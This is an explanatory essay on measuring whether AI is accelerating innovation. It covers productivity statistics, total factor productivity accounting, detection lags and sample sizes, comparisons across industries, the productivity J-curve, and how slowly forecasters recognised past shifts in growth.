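# Measuring whether AI is speeding up innovation

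## What a speedup in innovation is and how it reaches the data

Innovation is finding useful new knowledge and turning it into inventions, products and better ways of doing things. It speeds up when more of these appear in a year than used to. Artificial intelligence (AI) could plausibly cause a speedup, because scientists and engineers now use it to search the literature, write code, analyse data and propose designs. It is hard to tell whether it has, because nobody can observe the rate of innovation directly. Ideas have no natural unit, and a single discovery can matter more than ten thousand others. Economists therefore use indicators, which are measurable results of innovation such as papers, patents, approved drugs, solved problems and, eventually, growth in the output of the whole economy.

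### From a research task to the productivity statistics

The transistor, the tiny switch inside modern electronics, left traces of this kind at very uneven intervals. In 1947 the physicists John Bardeen and Walter Brattain, at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey, spent months on research tasks such as preparing semiconductor surfaces and taking electrical measurements. In December they found that a piece of germanium with two gold contacts amplified a signal. They filed for a patent in June 1948 and published a paper in July. The patent office granted the patent in October 1950, and pocket transistor radios went on sale in 1954.

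Adoption across the economy took far longer. Firms invested heavily in computers through the 1970s and 1980s, and some observers were baffled that the investment had not raised national productivity (Sytsma 2025, *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*). The surge that economists attribute to information technology came in the late 1990s, some fifty years after engineers had the transistor and the fundamentals of computer design (Baily, Byrne and colleagues 2026, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*).

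The transistor is only one example, and it may have been unusually slow. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, estimated typical delays for the United States. They went through the postwar budgets of five federal agencies and isolated the large changes in research and development (R&D) funding that were mostly unexpected and had no obvious economic cause. They then tracked a set of indicators for fifteen years after each change. The table lists their estimates for nondefense research beside the stages of the chain, giving the years in which each response was statistically distinguishable from zero.

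| Stage | Indicators available there | Years after a rise in research funding |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort | Number of researchers | 3 to 8 |
| Research task | Timed experiments, surveys, logs of AI use | No estimate |
| Finding and publication | Papers, solved problems, technology books | 3 to 8 (technology books) |
| Patent | Patent grants, weighted by stock-market value | 7 to 13 |
| Product | Drug approvals and other launches | No estimate |
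| Adoption | Surveys of firms | No estimate |
| Productivity | Total factor productivity | 8 to 15 |

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of combined labour and capital. Statisticians compute its growth as the part of output growth that measured inputs do not explain. Fieldhouse and Mertens use utilization-adjusted TFP, which corrects for how intensively firms use their workers and machines, so booms and slumps distort it less. When extra funding raised the government's accumulated stock of R&D by one percent, TFP eventually rose by about 0.2 percent.

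The order of the responses is probably a better guide to AI's effects than their exact timing. These estimates measure time from when Congress votes the money, but spending hardly moved for the first six quarters and peaked only after about six years. Scientists can start using an AI tool the day they sign up for it, so the early part of the chain could be much shorter. There is no such obvious way to shorten the later part, in which firms develop products and customers adopt them.

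### Faster tasks, more discovery, faster growth

Someone who says that AI is speeding up innovation may mean that researchers finish their tasks faster, that the world discovers more per year, or that the economy grows faster. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as proof of another.

Suppose an AI system lets a chemist write in an hour the analysis code that used to take a day. The laboratory discovers more only if writing the code was holding it up. If every compound still takes three weeks to make and test, that work is the bottleneck, a step that limits the speed of the whole process because AI does not speed it up. The chemist may spend the saved hours on teaching or on a minor paper. Discoveries per year can also rise without AI, because governments and companies hire more scientists. Economists account for this by using research productivity, which is the rate of progress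 in a field or economy divided by the research effort that produced it.

More discovery may not lead to faster growth either. Fieldhouse and Mertens found little evidence that extra defense research raised business productivity within fifteen years. Secrecy may keep the results from spreading, or the effect may take longer to appear than their method can track. Even an invention that is open to everyone may not be fully used at first. Sytsma notes that electric motors were available to American factories in the 1880s and 1890s, but productivity growth did not pick up until the 1920s. Early adopters replaced their steam engines with electric motors but kept the same factory layout. The gains came when owners rearranged production, because machines no longer had to stand near a central source of power.

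Growth can also pick up without any speedup in discovery. A company that uses a chatbot to answer customers' questions gets more done per employee without inventing anything. Labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, also rises when workers have more capital, so a wave of data-centre construction can raise it before TFP changes.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019) illustrate the difference with optical lenses. Lenses were directly useful to people who wore them as spectacles, and they also opened whole fields of inquiry when used in microscopes and telescopes. AI has both kinds of effect at once, and a national productivity figure combines them.

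### A higher level or a faster rate

An invention can raise growth temporarily. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and longer version of their article, gives the light bulb as an example. Electric light let people see their work better and have fewer accidents. As it spread across workplaces, output per hour grew faster. Once nearly every workplace had it, growth fell back to its old rate, but output per hour remained higher than it would have been without electric light.

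In a hypothetical economy, productivity starts at 100 and grows by 1 percent a year. An invention like the light bulb would add half a percentage point to growth for the ten years in which firms adopt it, while a different invention would add half a point permanently. With either one, productivity would reach 116 after ten years. After thirty years, it would reach about 142 with the temporary boost and 156 with the lasting one. Economists could not distinguish the two during the first decade, even with perfectly accurate productivity figures. They call a lasting change in the average growth rate of a series a trend break, and it takes time to establish that a change is lasting.

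Economists expect two kinds of technology to raise growth for longer than a light bulb does. One is the general purpose technology. In the usual definition, which Cockburn and colleagues set out, it has uses across many sectors, prompts further innovation in them, and keeps improving rapidly itself. The electric dynamo is an example. Factories first saved energy by replacing belts and shafts with wires and motors, then gained again from the new layouts that motors allowed. Growth stays high because each new light-bulb effect starts before the last has faded.

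The other is the invention in the method of invention, an idea that goes back to the economist Zvi Griliches's 1957 study of hybrid corn. Breeders could use double-cross hybridization repeatedly to develop new varieties suited to different localities, so it changed how they worked and not just what they sold. The microscope did the same for biology. Such an invention makes research cheaper or more powerful, so it can raise the number of discoveries year after year. But if each discovery takes more effort than the one before, the effect of a single improvement in tools eventually wears off too.

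A technology can belong to one category without the other. Cockburn and colleagues give the example of the OncoMouse, a genetically engineered laboratory mouse that changed biomedical research but has no obvious relevance to aerospace. Many research tools belong to neither category and only make an existing procedure a bit cheaper. Cockburn and colleagues thought deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, might belong to both.

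Baily and colleagues reach a similar view of generative AI, the kind that produces text, code and images. They point to a rise in AI-related patents, to disproportionately heavy use of the chatbot Claude by programmers and scientists, and to roughly sixty public companies a quarter that mention AI alongside research or discovery on their conference calls. They call this evidence suggestive, which seems right, because it shows that people do research on AI and with AI but doesn't measure whether the rate of discovery has risen.

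### Six tests for an indicator

An indicator's usefulness for measuring AI's effect on innovation depends first on how long that effect takes to appear in the data. The delay is the sum of two lags. The gestation lag is the time between a discovery and its effect on a given measure, and the publication lag is the time between an event and the release of the figure that records it. Most US patent applications stay confidential for 18 months after filing, so a count of published applications trails discoveries by at least that long plus the time inventors needed to get from a finding to a filing.

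Noise is movement in a measure that has nothing to do with the underlying rate of innovation, as when a recession cuts sales or a patent office clears a backlog and grants jump. Revision is a later change to a published figure. Statistical agencies publish early estimates from incomplete returns and correct them as fuller data come in, and these corrections can erase an apparent speedup.

Attribution means showing that AI, rather than something else happening at the same time, caused a change. The American productivity slowdown after the 1960s shows how hard this can be. It coincided with a decline in public investment in R&D, but Fieldhouse and Mertens point out that business R&D and public infrastructure had also been growing faster before the 1970s, so slower growth in either could have contributed. To separate these influences, they used about seventy years of data, which included many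 separate increases and cuts in funding. Economists have only one episode of generative AI to study so far, and it reached most rich countries at about the same time.

Economists can also miss an effect that AI does have. Earlier information technology, including earlier kinds of AI, is part of the existing growth trend, and Baily and colleagues warn that its contribution may be fading. If it is, generative AI would have to make up the loss before total growth rose at all, so growth could stay flat even if AI were having a large effect.

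The sixth test is for measure inflation, in which a count rises because AI makes the counted thing easier to produce, without a matching rise in discovery. Researchers can use a language model to draft literature reviews and grant applications. Baily and colleagues consider it an open question whether this saves effort overall, once somebody has checked and edited the drafts. The number of documents could rise either way. Papers and patent applications are especially exposed because both consist largely of text. Productivity statistics are less exposed because they are based mostly on things customers have paid for.

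### How many observations a speedup takes

Noise alone sets a minimum wait before a speedup can be detected. Suppose an indicator has fluctuated around a known average with standard deviation σ, roughly the typical distance of one reading from that average. Then the average rises by δ and stays there. After n periods, the mean of the new readings has a standard error of σ/√n, so halving the standard error takes four times as many readings.

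An analyst who accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm announces a speedup when the new mean exceeds the old average by more than 1.645 standard errors. To have an 80 percent chance of catching a real speedup, the analyst needs the true change to be another 0.842 standard errors above that line. The change must therefore equal about 2.49 standard errors in all, and solving for n gives

n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 6.2 × (σ/δ)²

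This is the standard one-sided sample-size formula, which the online calculator *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Test 1 Mean* also uses. With a standard deviation of 2 and a change of 1, it gives 6.2 × 4, or about 25 periods. Because the formula squares the ratio of the standard deviation to the change, a change of 0.5 needs about 100 periods, and a change of 2 needs about 7.

A period may be a quarter or a year, but using quarterly figures does not make the wait four times shorter, because quarterly growth rates are noisier than annual ones. If the noise is independent from quarter to quarter, an annualised quarterly growth rate has twice the standard deviation of an annual one. The formula then requires four times as many readings, which take the same calendar time to collect.

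The multiplier of 6.2 is for a one-sided test, which detects only a rise. A two-sided test, which also detects slowdowns, requires more data. Hall (2016), in *The Statistical Power Of One-Sample Location Hypothesis Tests*, puts the two-sided requirement at 784 observations for a change of a tenth of a standard deviation. That implies a multiplier of about 7.8, or 31 periods in the example.

The rule makes several optimistic assumptions. It treats the old average as known. If the analyst has to estimate that average from 50 earlier periods, the wait in the example roughly doubles, to about 50 periods. With fewer than 25 earlier periods, the analyst cannot reach the same standard with any amount of new data. The rule also assumes that the speedup arrives at full strength in the first period, but adoption is usually gradual. The 5 percent risk applies to a single test on a date fixed in advance.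 An analyst who checks every quarter and announces a speedup the first time the data cross the threshold will raise false alarms much more often.

The assumption of independent observations matters most for economic data, which often show serial correlation. A high reading tends to follow another high reading, because booms and recessions last for more than one period, so the later reading partly repeats the earlier one. Kirchner (1996), in *Data Analysis Toolkit #11*, gives a common approximation: n readings carry as much information as n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between the noise in neighbouring readings. At ρ = 0.5 the fraction is one third, so the example needs 75 periods instead of 25. Weatherhead and colleagues (1998), writing about trends in instrument records, likewise tie the years of data needed to the variability and autocorrelation of the noise.

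An analyst who ignores serial correlation reaches an answer sooner, but that answer is often wrong. Kirchner simulated series of 100 readings with no trend and ran a standard trend test on them, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 percent. The actual rate was about 30 percent at ρ = 0.5 and could exceed 50 percent at ρ = 0.9. Some of the spurious trends look convincing on a chart.

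## What productivity statistics measure and what they show

By mid-2026 the two main American measures of productivity were moving in opposite directions. Output per hour was growing about 2 percent a year, well above its pace in the 2010s, but utilization-adjusted TFP had fallen slightly over the latest year.

### TFP growth as a remainder

Suppose an economy's output Y depends on its capital K, its labour L and a factor A for how effectively it combines them, so that Y = A × F(K, L). The growth of A is TFP growth. Over a short period it is approximately

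g(A) = g(Y) − s(K) × g(K) − s(L) × g(L)

where g is a growth rate and s(K) and s(L) are the shares of capital and labour in total costs, which add up to one. The shares serve as weights because a firm in a competitive market pays for an input roughly what that input adds to its output. If capital accounts for 38 percent of costs, 1 percent more capital should raise output by about 0.38 percent.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that in American private business outside farming, output grew by 2.6 percent in 2025, capital by 2.7 percent and labour by 1.1 percent. It puts the combined growth of the two inputs at 1.7 percent, which implies a capital share of about 0.38. Capital therefore contributed about 1.0 point of output growth (0.38 × 2.7) and labour about 0.7 (0.62 × 1.1). Subtracting both from 2.6 leaves 0.9 points for total factor productivity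 growth. The Bureau's own figure, computed before rounding, is 0.8 percent.

Most of the work goes into measuring the inputs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics combines 90 types of asset using estimated rental prices. A dollar's worth of servers therefore counts for more than a dollar's worth of office building, because servers lose value faster and have to earn more each year. The Bureau also sorts hours by workers' age, education and sex, and gives more weight to the better-paid groups. The estimate for the latest year is preliminary because it uses only six broad classes of asset. The Bureau first put 2024 productivity growth for private business at 1.3 percent and has since raised it to 1.6 percent.

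Because TFP is a remainder, it includes everything that affects output but isn't counted in the inputs. The Bureau lists technological change, efficiency improvements, returns to scale and the reallocation of resources. If shoppers switch from a badly run chain of stores to a well-run one, TFP rises even though nobody has invented anything. TFP also includes errors in measuring output.

TFP also leaves out part of the gains from innovation, because the Bureau treats software and R&D as capital and attributes the returns firms earn on them to capital. But it values R&D by what firms spend, adjusted for prices. If AI let laboratories make twice as many discoveries for the same money, measured R&D capital would stay the same, and the extra output would raise TFP once the discoveries were used in products. That makes TFP a better candidate than output per hour for detecting a speedup in innovation.

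### Correcting for effort and running time

A factory that gets more orders can run its machines for 60 hours a week instead of 40, and its staff can work harder in each paid hour. It still owns the same machines, so measured capital doesn't change. Output rises by more than the measured inputs can explain, and statisticians record higher TFP. In a slump, the factory uses its machines and staff less intensively, and recorded TFP falls even if its technology hasn't changed.

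Susanto Basu, John Fernald and Miles Kimball developed a correction for utilization, meaning how hard employees work and how long machines run, in *Are Technology Improvements Contractionary?* (2006). Nobody observes either across a whole economy, but statistical agencies do record hours per worker. A firm that wants more output quickly, at the lowest cost, tends to lengthen hours, demand more effort and run its machines longer all at once, so hours per worker can stand in for the other two. Basu and colleagues estimated how much extra output accompanies a rise in hours per worker in each industry, and took that as the effect of utilization.

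The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco applies this method every quarter and subtracts the result from ordinary TFP growth. The figures below are annualised growth rates, in percent, for the whole business sector, from the August 10, 2026 update of the bank's *Total Factor Productivity*. The last row averages the four quarters.

| Quarter | Output per hour | TFP | Utilization | Utilization-adjusted TFP |
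|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, third | 4.55 | 3.52 | 1.16 | 2.35 |
| 2025, fourth | 2.33 | 1.02 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| 2026, first | 0.08 | 0.18 | 2.32 | −2.13 |
| 2026, second | 1.20 | −0.34 | 1.85 | −2.19 |
| Average | 2.04 | 1.10 | 1.51 | −0.42 |

American firms probably did not know less about how to produce things in June 2026 than a year earlier. The series went from plus 2.4 to minus 2.2 percent within a year, so it contains a lot of noise, and four quarters are too few to average it out. Still, other calculations also show weak TFP growth. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told the Chinese news outlet Yicai that the gains in output per hour in 2024 and 2025 had not come from TFP, and that TFP growth in 2026 was negative (Feng 2026, *Has AI Really Raised Productivity?*).

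The adjustment leaves several distortions in place. Basu and colleagues also corrected for imperfect competition and for shifts of resources between industries, but the San Francisco Fed omits both corrections because quarterly data are too limited. When firms have market power, the shares no longer measure how much each input adds to output, so part of an ordinary expansion can look like better technology. The utilization adjustment also assumes that hours per worker move with effort. If people work longer or shorter weeks for reasons unrelated to demand, the error in estimated utilization will produce an equal and opposite error in adjusted TFP.

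### Why output per hour grew faster

Output per hour grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, according to Syverson's *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026), a paper for the Economic Innovation Group, an American policy research organisation. Syverson starts in mid-2022 because productivity jumped and fell back during the pandemic, probably mostly due to changes in the mix of people at work and the use of capacity. Growth was still close to 2.2 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

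An increase in annual growth from 1.5 to 2.2 percent would leave output per person about 7 percent higher after a decade than it would otherwise be. That is a large gain, but growth was even faster between 1995 and 2004, at nearly 3 percent a year.

Growth in output per hour is the sum of TFP growth, the contribution of changes in the composition of the workforce, and capital deepening, which is growth in capital per hour worked multiplied by capital's share of costs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes these figures for private nonfarm business in percentage points a year. It does not adjust its TFP figures for utilization, and the parts may not add up exactly because of rounding.

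| | 2007–19 | 2019–25 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Capital deepening | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Workforce composition | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| TFP | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

Capital deepening explains much of why output per hour grows faster than TFP, both in these years and in earlier ones. It explains less of the recent pickup in growth in output per hour, which was 0.7 percentage points higher in 2019–25 than in 2007–19. Capital deepening contributed 0.2 points of that increase and TFP contributed 0.4.

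Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster give capital deepening a bigger role in the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026). They find that output per hour and utilization-adjusted TFP rose together until 2022, then diverged as companies invested heavily in AI and data centres. They think workers have better tools, but the economy has not yet become much more efficient at using its combined inputs. Their statistical model finds weaker signs of a lasting acceleration in TFP than in output per hour. They see a precedent around mid-1996, when output per hour began to pull ahead of TFP before the full benefits of computers had appeared in the data.

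Over the latest year, however, utilization mattered more than capital. Output per hour grew about 2.5 points faster than adjusted TFP in the four quarters to mid-2026. Rising utilization accounts for about 1.5 of those points, and capital deepening and workforce composition together account for about 0.9. AI could have contributed to the higher utilization without making anyone more inventive, because suppliers run their plants harder when they have more orders. Jason Furman, a former chair of the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, told Feng that AI still affects the American economy mainly through demand, because building data centres creates orders and jobs.

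Most of the extra capital was not AI hardware either, at least up to 2024. Computers and other information processing equipment added 0.1 percentage points to growth in output per hour that year, compared with 0.2 in 2007–19 and 0.5 in the 1990s. R&D added 0.3, and other intellectual property, which is largely software, added 0.4. The Bureau's first estimates for 2025, when AI investment was much larger, do not include this breakdown.

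Capital per hour also rises when people work fewer hours. It grew by 2.7 percent in 2024, compared with 1.8 percent a year in 2007–19. Most of the difference arose because hours fell slightly instead of growing by 0.6 percent. An undercount of hours would therefore inflate capital per hour. The Productivity Institute, a British research body, warns in its commentary *Q1 2026* that productivity estimates will be biased if the benchmark data omit unauthorized immigrants who are still working. If the statistics counted these workers' output but not their hours, output per hour would look too high, and a growing undercount would look like faster productivity growth.

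### Whether AI caused the pickup

Output per hour began to accelerate around the middle of 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, which makes the acceleration harder to attribute to AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by economists on the staff of the Federal Reserve Board, concludes that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far and that the pickup probably reflects factors that predate generative AI. It also reports that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

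Syverson agrees that AI is unlikely to have started the acceleration on its own, because AI investment was still small relative to the economy. A more likely trigger is the burst of business formation and job changes during the pandemic, which came at about the right time. But AI may have helped sustain the acceleration, since the pandemic's effects could have faded while AI's grew, leaving the total much the same. Syverson considers AI a more plausible driver the longer the acceleration lasts.

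Furman roughly estimated to Feng that AI may have added a total of about half a percentage point to productivity since 2019. By Furman's calculation, output per hour has grown 2.1 percent a year since the end of 2019. Growth at the 2010s rate of 1.5 percent a year would have left productivity roughly 4 points lower by mid-2026, so AI would account for about an eighth of the improvement.

Even if AI has only a small effect on productivity, it may have a larger one on research, because a result such as a theorem adds nothing to business output until somebody uses it in a product. Carollo and colleagues think AI tools already appear to be speeding up R&D, and one of their examples is the resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

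Comparing industries is one way to avoid the problem of timing. If AI is raising productivity, growth should have picked up most where firms use AI most. Syverson calculated each sector's contribution to national productivity growth by multiplying its productivity growth by its share of all hours worked. He then compared the change in that contribution between 2007–19 and 2019–25 with the share of the sector's firms, weighted by employment, that reported using AI in a 2025 Census Bureau survey. Adoption was highest in information, finance and professional services, and lowest in mining, construction, and hotels and restaurants.

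Sectors with more AI use tended to show a larger pickup in productivity growth, but the relationship was too weak to rule out chance. This was largely because of retail, which reported little AI use even though its productivity accelerated sharply. When Syverson left retail out, the correlation more than doubled and chance became a much less likely explanation.

Syverson describes leaving retail out as living dangerously, and there is little justification for it. An analyst who sees a pattern and then drops the one sector that doesn't fit it will find relationships that are not there. Retail's improvement also seems real. It was one of the two industries that led TFP growth in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025), and the Bureau reports that its output per hour rose another 2.9 percent in 2025. Large gains in a sector with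 little AI are direct evidence that something else has been raising productivity, and it could be doing so in other sectors too.

The same industry figures contain a result more favourable to AI. TFP contributed 0.3 points more to output growth in 2019–24 than in 2007–19, and professional and technical services, a sector that uses AI heavily, accounted for 0.2 points of that increase. However, the later periods in this comparison and Syverson's both start in 2019, and generative AI was barely in use for the first half of either. A sector that benefited from remote work in 2021 could therefore look like one that benefited from AI.

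Weighting sectors by size is appropriate for explaining national productivity growth, but it can also hide a strong effect of AI in a small sector that uses it heavily. Suppose productivity growth rises from 1 to 3 percent in two sectors, one with 10 percent of the country's hours worked and the other with 2 percent. The increase in the first sector adds 0.2 percentage points to national growth, while the increase in the second adds only 0.04.

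Three other Federal Reserve economists avoided that problem in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) by comparing growth rates directly. They sorted industries into groups with high, medium and low exposure to AI and followed output per hour in each. Productivity grows faster in the high group (information, finance, and professional and business services) than in the others, but it also did before generative AI, and the gap has not clearly widened. Retail is in the medium group, so it can't distort the comparison between high and low.

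Soto and colleagues suggest that a widening gap could be early evidence of AI's effect, if the exposed industries were not already on a different path. But measurement could hide such an effect. Statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, so they may miss part of a gain that firms pass on in lower prices. AI's benefits may also show up in the industries that buy AI-assisted services rather than those that supply them.

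The answer also depends on when economists assume AI arrived. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* (the BEA is the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts) finds in its baseline model that AI raises productivity and saves on inputs. The results are less robust in another version of the model, which uses different assumptions about when AI became pervasive.

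All these comparisons can miss gains from innovation. They test for gains in the industries that use AI, but a discovery made with AI may raise productivity in another industry. If a laboratory used AI to find a better cement, the gain would appear in construction, one of the industries that use AI least.

### The productivity J-curve

Some economists expect productivity figures to look weak at this stage even if AI turns out to be very important. Syverson, with Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock, calls this pattern the productivity J-curve. Firms have to train staff, redesign jobs and reorganise departments to get much out of a general purpose technology. This work is investment, because it uses resources now to bring benefits later, but it is intangible and national accounts mostly ignore it. If a company pays twenty people to reorganise its work around AI, statisticians count their hours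 but no output, whereas they would count an office building put up by the same people as output.

An imaginary economy of a hundred workers who make 100 units a year illustrates both halves of the curve. In years one and two, five of them stop producing and redesign the work, so measured output is 95 units. In year three they return to production, and the redesign allows the hundred workers to make 102 units. Measured output per worker falls by 5 percent in the first year, stays flat in the second and rises by more than 7 percent in the third.

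Proper accounts would count the redesign as output. It was worth 5 units in each of the first two years, so true output stayed at 100. In the third year the economy had 10 units of intangible capital, and the 2 extra units of output were the return on it. If that is an ordinary return for this kind of capital, TFP never changed. Statisticians miss the redesign first as an output and later as an input, so measured productivity growth is too low early on and too high afterwards.

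People could use this argument to explain away almost any disappointing figure. Syverson describes work on earlier technologies in which measured productivity could be too low for well over a decade, and the cumulative error could exceed 10 percent. Syverson concludes that slow measured growth alongside wide adoption does not rule out an effect from AI.

The argument has limits, because unmeasured investment has to keep rising to hold measured growth down. In the example, output fell only in the year when the five workers moved, even though they were still redesigning in the second year. As a rough rule, unmeasured investment must rise by at least 1 percent of output in a year to lower that year's measured growth by a percentage point. Adjusted TFP growth was minus 0.4 percent in the latest four quarters. Unmeasured investment would have had to rise by at least 1.4 percent of business output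 in that single year to bring the figure up to 1 percent, about the average TFP growth of 2019–25.

That much reorganising seems unlikely in an economy where most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Furman described three groups of firms to Feng. Some have hired people to experiment with AI but have gained little so far, which is the J-curve on a small scale. Most have not seriously adopted AI. Perhaps a tenth have worked out how to use it and have gained a lot. If Furman is right, low adoption explains much of the weakness in the national figures, and hidden investment explains less.

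If firms are hardly using AI, productivity should improve as they use it more. If they are instead investing in ways the accounts miss, surveys should find staff spending more and more time on training and redesign, and the earliest adopters should see gains first. It would count against the J-curve if early adopters finished reorganising and, years later, were still no more productive than similar firms that had waited. It would also count against the J-curve if whole industries came to use AI intensively and the gap that Soto and colleagues track stayed flat. But the dip may last more than a decade, so a defender of the J-curve could reasonably argue for waiting several more years.

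Weak productivity figures are better evidence against very large effects from AI than against small ones. Past general purpose technologies raised annual productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two. Syverson notes that some enthusiasts expect AI to add 5 to 10 points a year for several years. Unmeasured investment could hide an extra 5 points of growth for three years only if it absorbed an additional 15 percent of the economy's output. People would notice so many workers leaving ordinary production, even if the national accounts did not record what they were making. The figures up to mid-2026 are therefore good evidence that AI had not yet caused an economy-wide boom on that scale, but they can't rule out an effect of half a point.

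## How long a change in productivity growth takes to recognise

Since the Second World War, output per hour in the United States has alternated between long periods of fast and slow growth. Growth slowed in the early 1970s, picked up in the mid-1990s and slowed again around 2005. Economists took about five years to accept each of the first two shifts, though all three are easy to see on a chart today. A boom caused by AI would have to show up in the same statistics, so those two delays are a useful guide to how soon anyone would notice it.

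### What forecasters believed at the time

In early 1970 the president's Council of Economic Advisers expected productivity to grow by 2.8 percent a year in the long run. Economists now date the slowdown to about 1973. The Council lowered its forecast to 2.4 percent in 1974, 2.1 percent in 1977 and 1.5 percent in 1979, which was roughly how fast productivity had been growing for most of the decade.

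*Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collected these forecasts from old government reports and did the same for the 1990s. The table shows three forecasts from the start of each year, in percent: the Congressional Budget Office's (CBO), the Council's, and the average answer in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The last column gives the results of a simple statistical rule, the Kalman filter, applied to the data available each January.

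| Year | CBO | Council | Survey | Kalman filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 1996 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 1997 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 1998 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 1999 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 2000 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 2001 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 2002 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 2003 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 2004 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

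The acceleration began around the middle of the decade. By early 1999 the Council and the survey had raised their forecasts by only 0.1 points, and then all three sources raised theirs by 0.5 to 0.7 points within a year. Individual experts were no quicker to recognise it. Alan Blinder put the trend at 1.1 percent in 1997, and Robert Gordon raised his estimate from 1.85 percent in 1999 to 2.5 percent in 2003.

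### How 1996 looked in 1996

The forecasters' mistake was understandable, because the early figures showed productivity growth falling sharply. The St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026) reports that in the first estimates, growth over four quarters fell from 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 1995 to 0.4 percent a year later, while in the revised data it rose from 1.6 to 2.5 percent. In January 1997 the official growth rate for 1996 was 0.7 percent. By January 2000 statisticians had revised it to 2.7 percent.

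Estimates for earlier years were also revised. The FRED Blog's *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (2026) compares three estimates of average productivity growth between 1989 and 1995: 0.89 percent in the data of September 1996, 1.40 percent in those of February 2000 and 1.51 percent in those of June 2026. The estimate rose partly because the national accountants began in 1999 to count software purchases as investment, which added them to output. That revision raised measured growth throughout the decade, but it did not create the acceleration. Edge and colleagues cite a government estimate that the changes of method added 0.4 percentage points a year to GDP growth in 1987–94 and only 0.2 points in 1995–98.

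Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, guessed correctly in 1996 that the official productivity figures were wrong. Many of his colleagues wanted to raise interest rates because unemployment was falling, but he argued that computers had made firms more productive, and the Fed held its rate at 5.25 percent. According to *The AI Moment?* (Daly, 2026), the evidence for his view was that firms were investing heavily in information technology and executives were reporting specific gains, such as retailers holding less stock and trucking companies using GPS to avoid running trucks empty.

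Daly, who runs the San Francisco Fed, attributes Greenspan's success more to his methods than to luck, but one success isn't enough to show that she is right. Firms had invested heavily in computers in the 1980s too, and an official who inferred faster productivity growth from that investment would have been wrong for about a decade. Reports from firms can suggest that the statistics are missing something, but not how much.

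### How the Kalman filter updates an estimate

Edge and colleagues asked whether the forecasters had been slow or merely careful. Their model assumes that productivity growth in any year is the sum of a trend and a one-off disturbance, and that the trend itself drifts by a small random amount each year. An analyst sees only the total. Under these assumptions, the best way to estimate the trend is the Kalman filter, which in this case comes down to one line of arithmetic:

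new estimate = old estimate + λ × (actual growth − old estimate)

The term in brackets is the surprise in the latest figure. The gain, λ, is the fraction of that surprise the analyst attributes to the trend. It depends on how much the trend usually drifts compared with the size of the disturbances. Edge and colleagues used a gain of 0.115 for annual data, based on earlier work by James Stock and Mark Watson. In their formula, that gain implies that the trend's typical yearly change is only about an eighth the size of a typical disturbance.

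Suppose the estimate is 1.5 percent and productivity then grows by 3.5 percent. The surprise is 2 points, so the analyst raises the estimate by 0.23 points to 1.73 percent. If growth returns to 1.5 percent the next year, the estimate falls to 1.70 percent.

Suppose that the trend jumps from 1.5 to 3 percent and stays there, with no noise. The estimate is 1.7 percent after one year, 2.2 percent after five and 2.6 percent after ten. The estimate takes nearly six years to reflect half of the increase.

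The forecasters behaved much as if they were using this rule. The filter's estimates in the table dip in 1997 and 2002 and rise sharply in 2000, as the survey's do. When Edge and colleagues reran the filter on the revised data of 2004, the estimate for 1997 was 1.7 percent instead of 1.0, so bad data had misled people about the level of growth. But even with the revised data, the estimate rose only from 1.7 percent in 1995 to 2.0 percent in 2001, so better statistics would have removed the false slowdown without making the acceleration obvious.

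A larger gain would have produced faster responses but also more mistakes. With a gain of 0.219, the estimated trend fell from 2.8 percent in 1974 to 1.2 percent in 1976, then climbed back to 1.9 percent in 1977. The data are little help in choosing between the two gains. One study that Edge and colleagues cite found a range of plausible gains that included zero, and a gain of zero would mean that the trend never changes.

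John Williams, one of the three economists and now head of the New York Fed, called this difficulty "the recognition problem" in a May 2026 speech, *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking*. Year-over-year productivity growth has ranged from minus 2 to 7 percent. It averaged around 3 percent in the fast eras and around 1.5 percent in the slow ones, a difference about one-sixth the size of that range. Williams added that the filter had continued to track professional forecasters in the two decades after its publication. That is good evidence about how forecasters learn, but it doesn't prove that nobody could do better.

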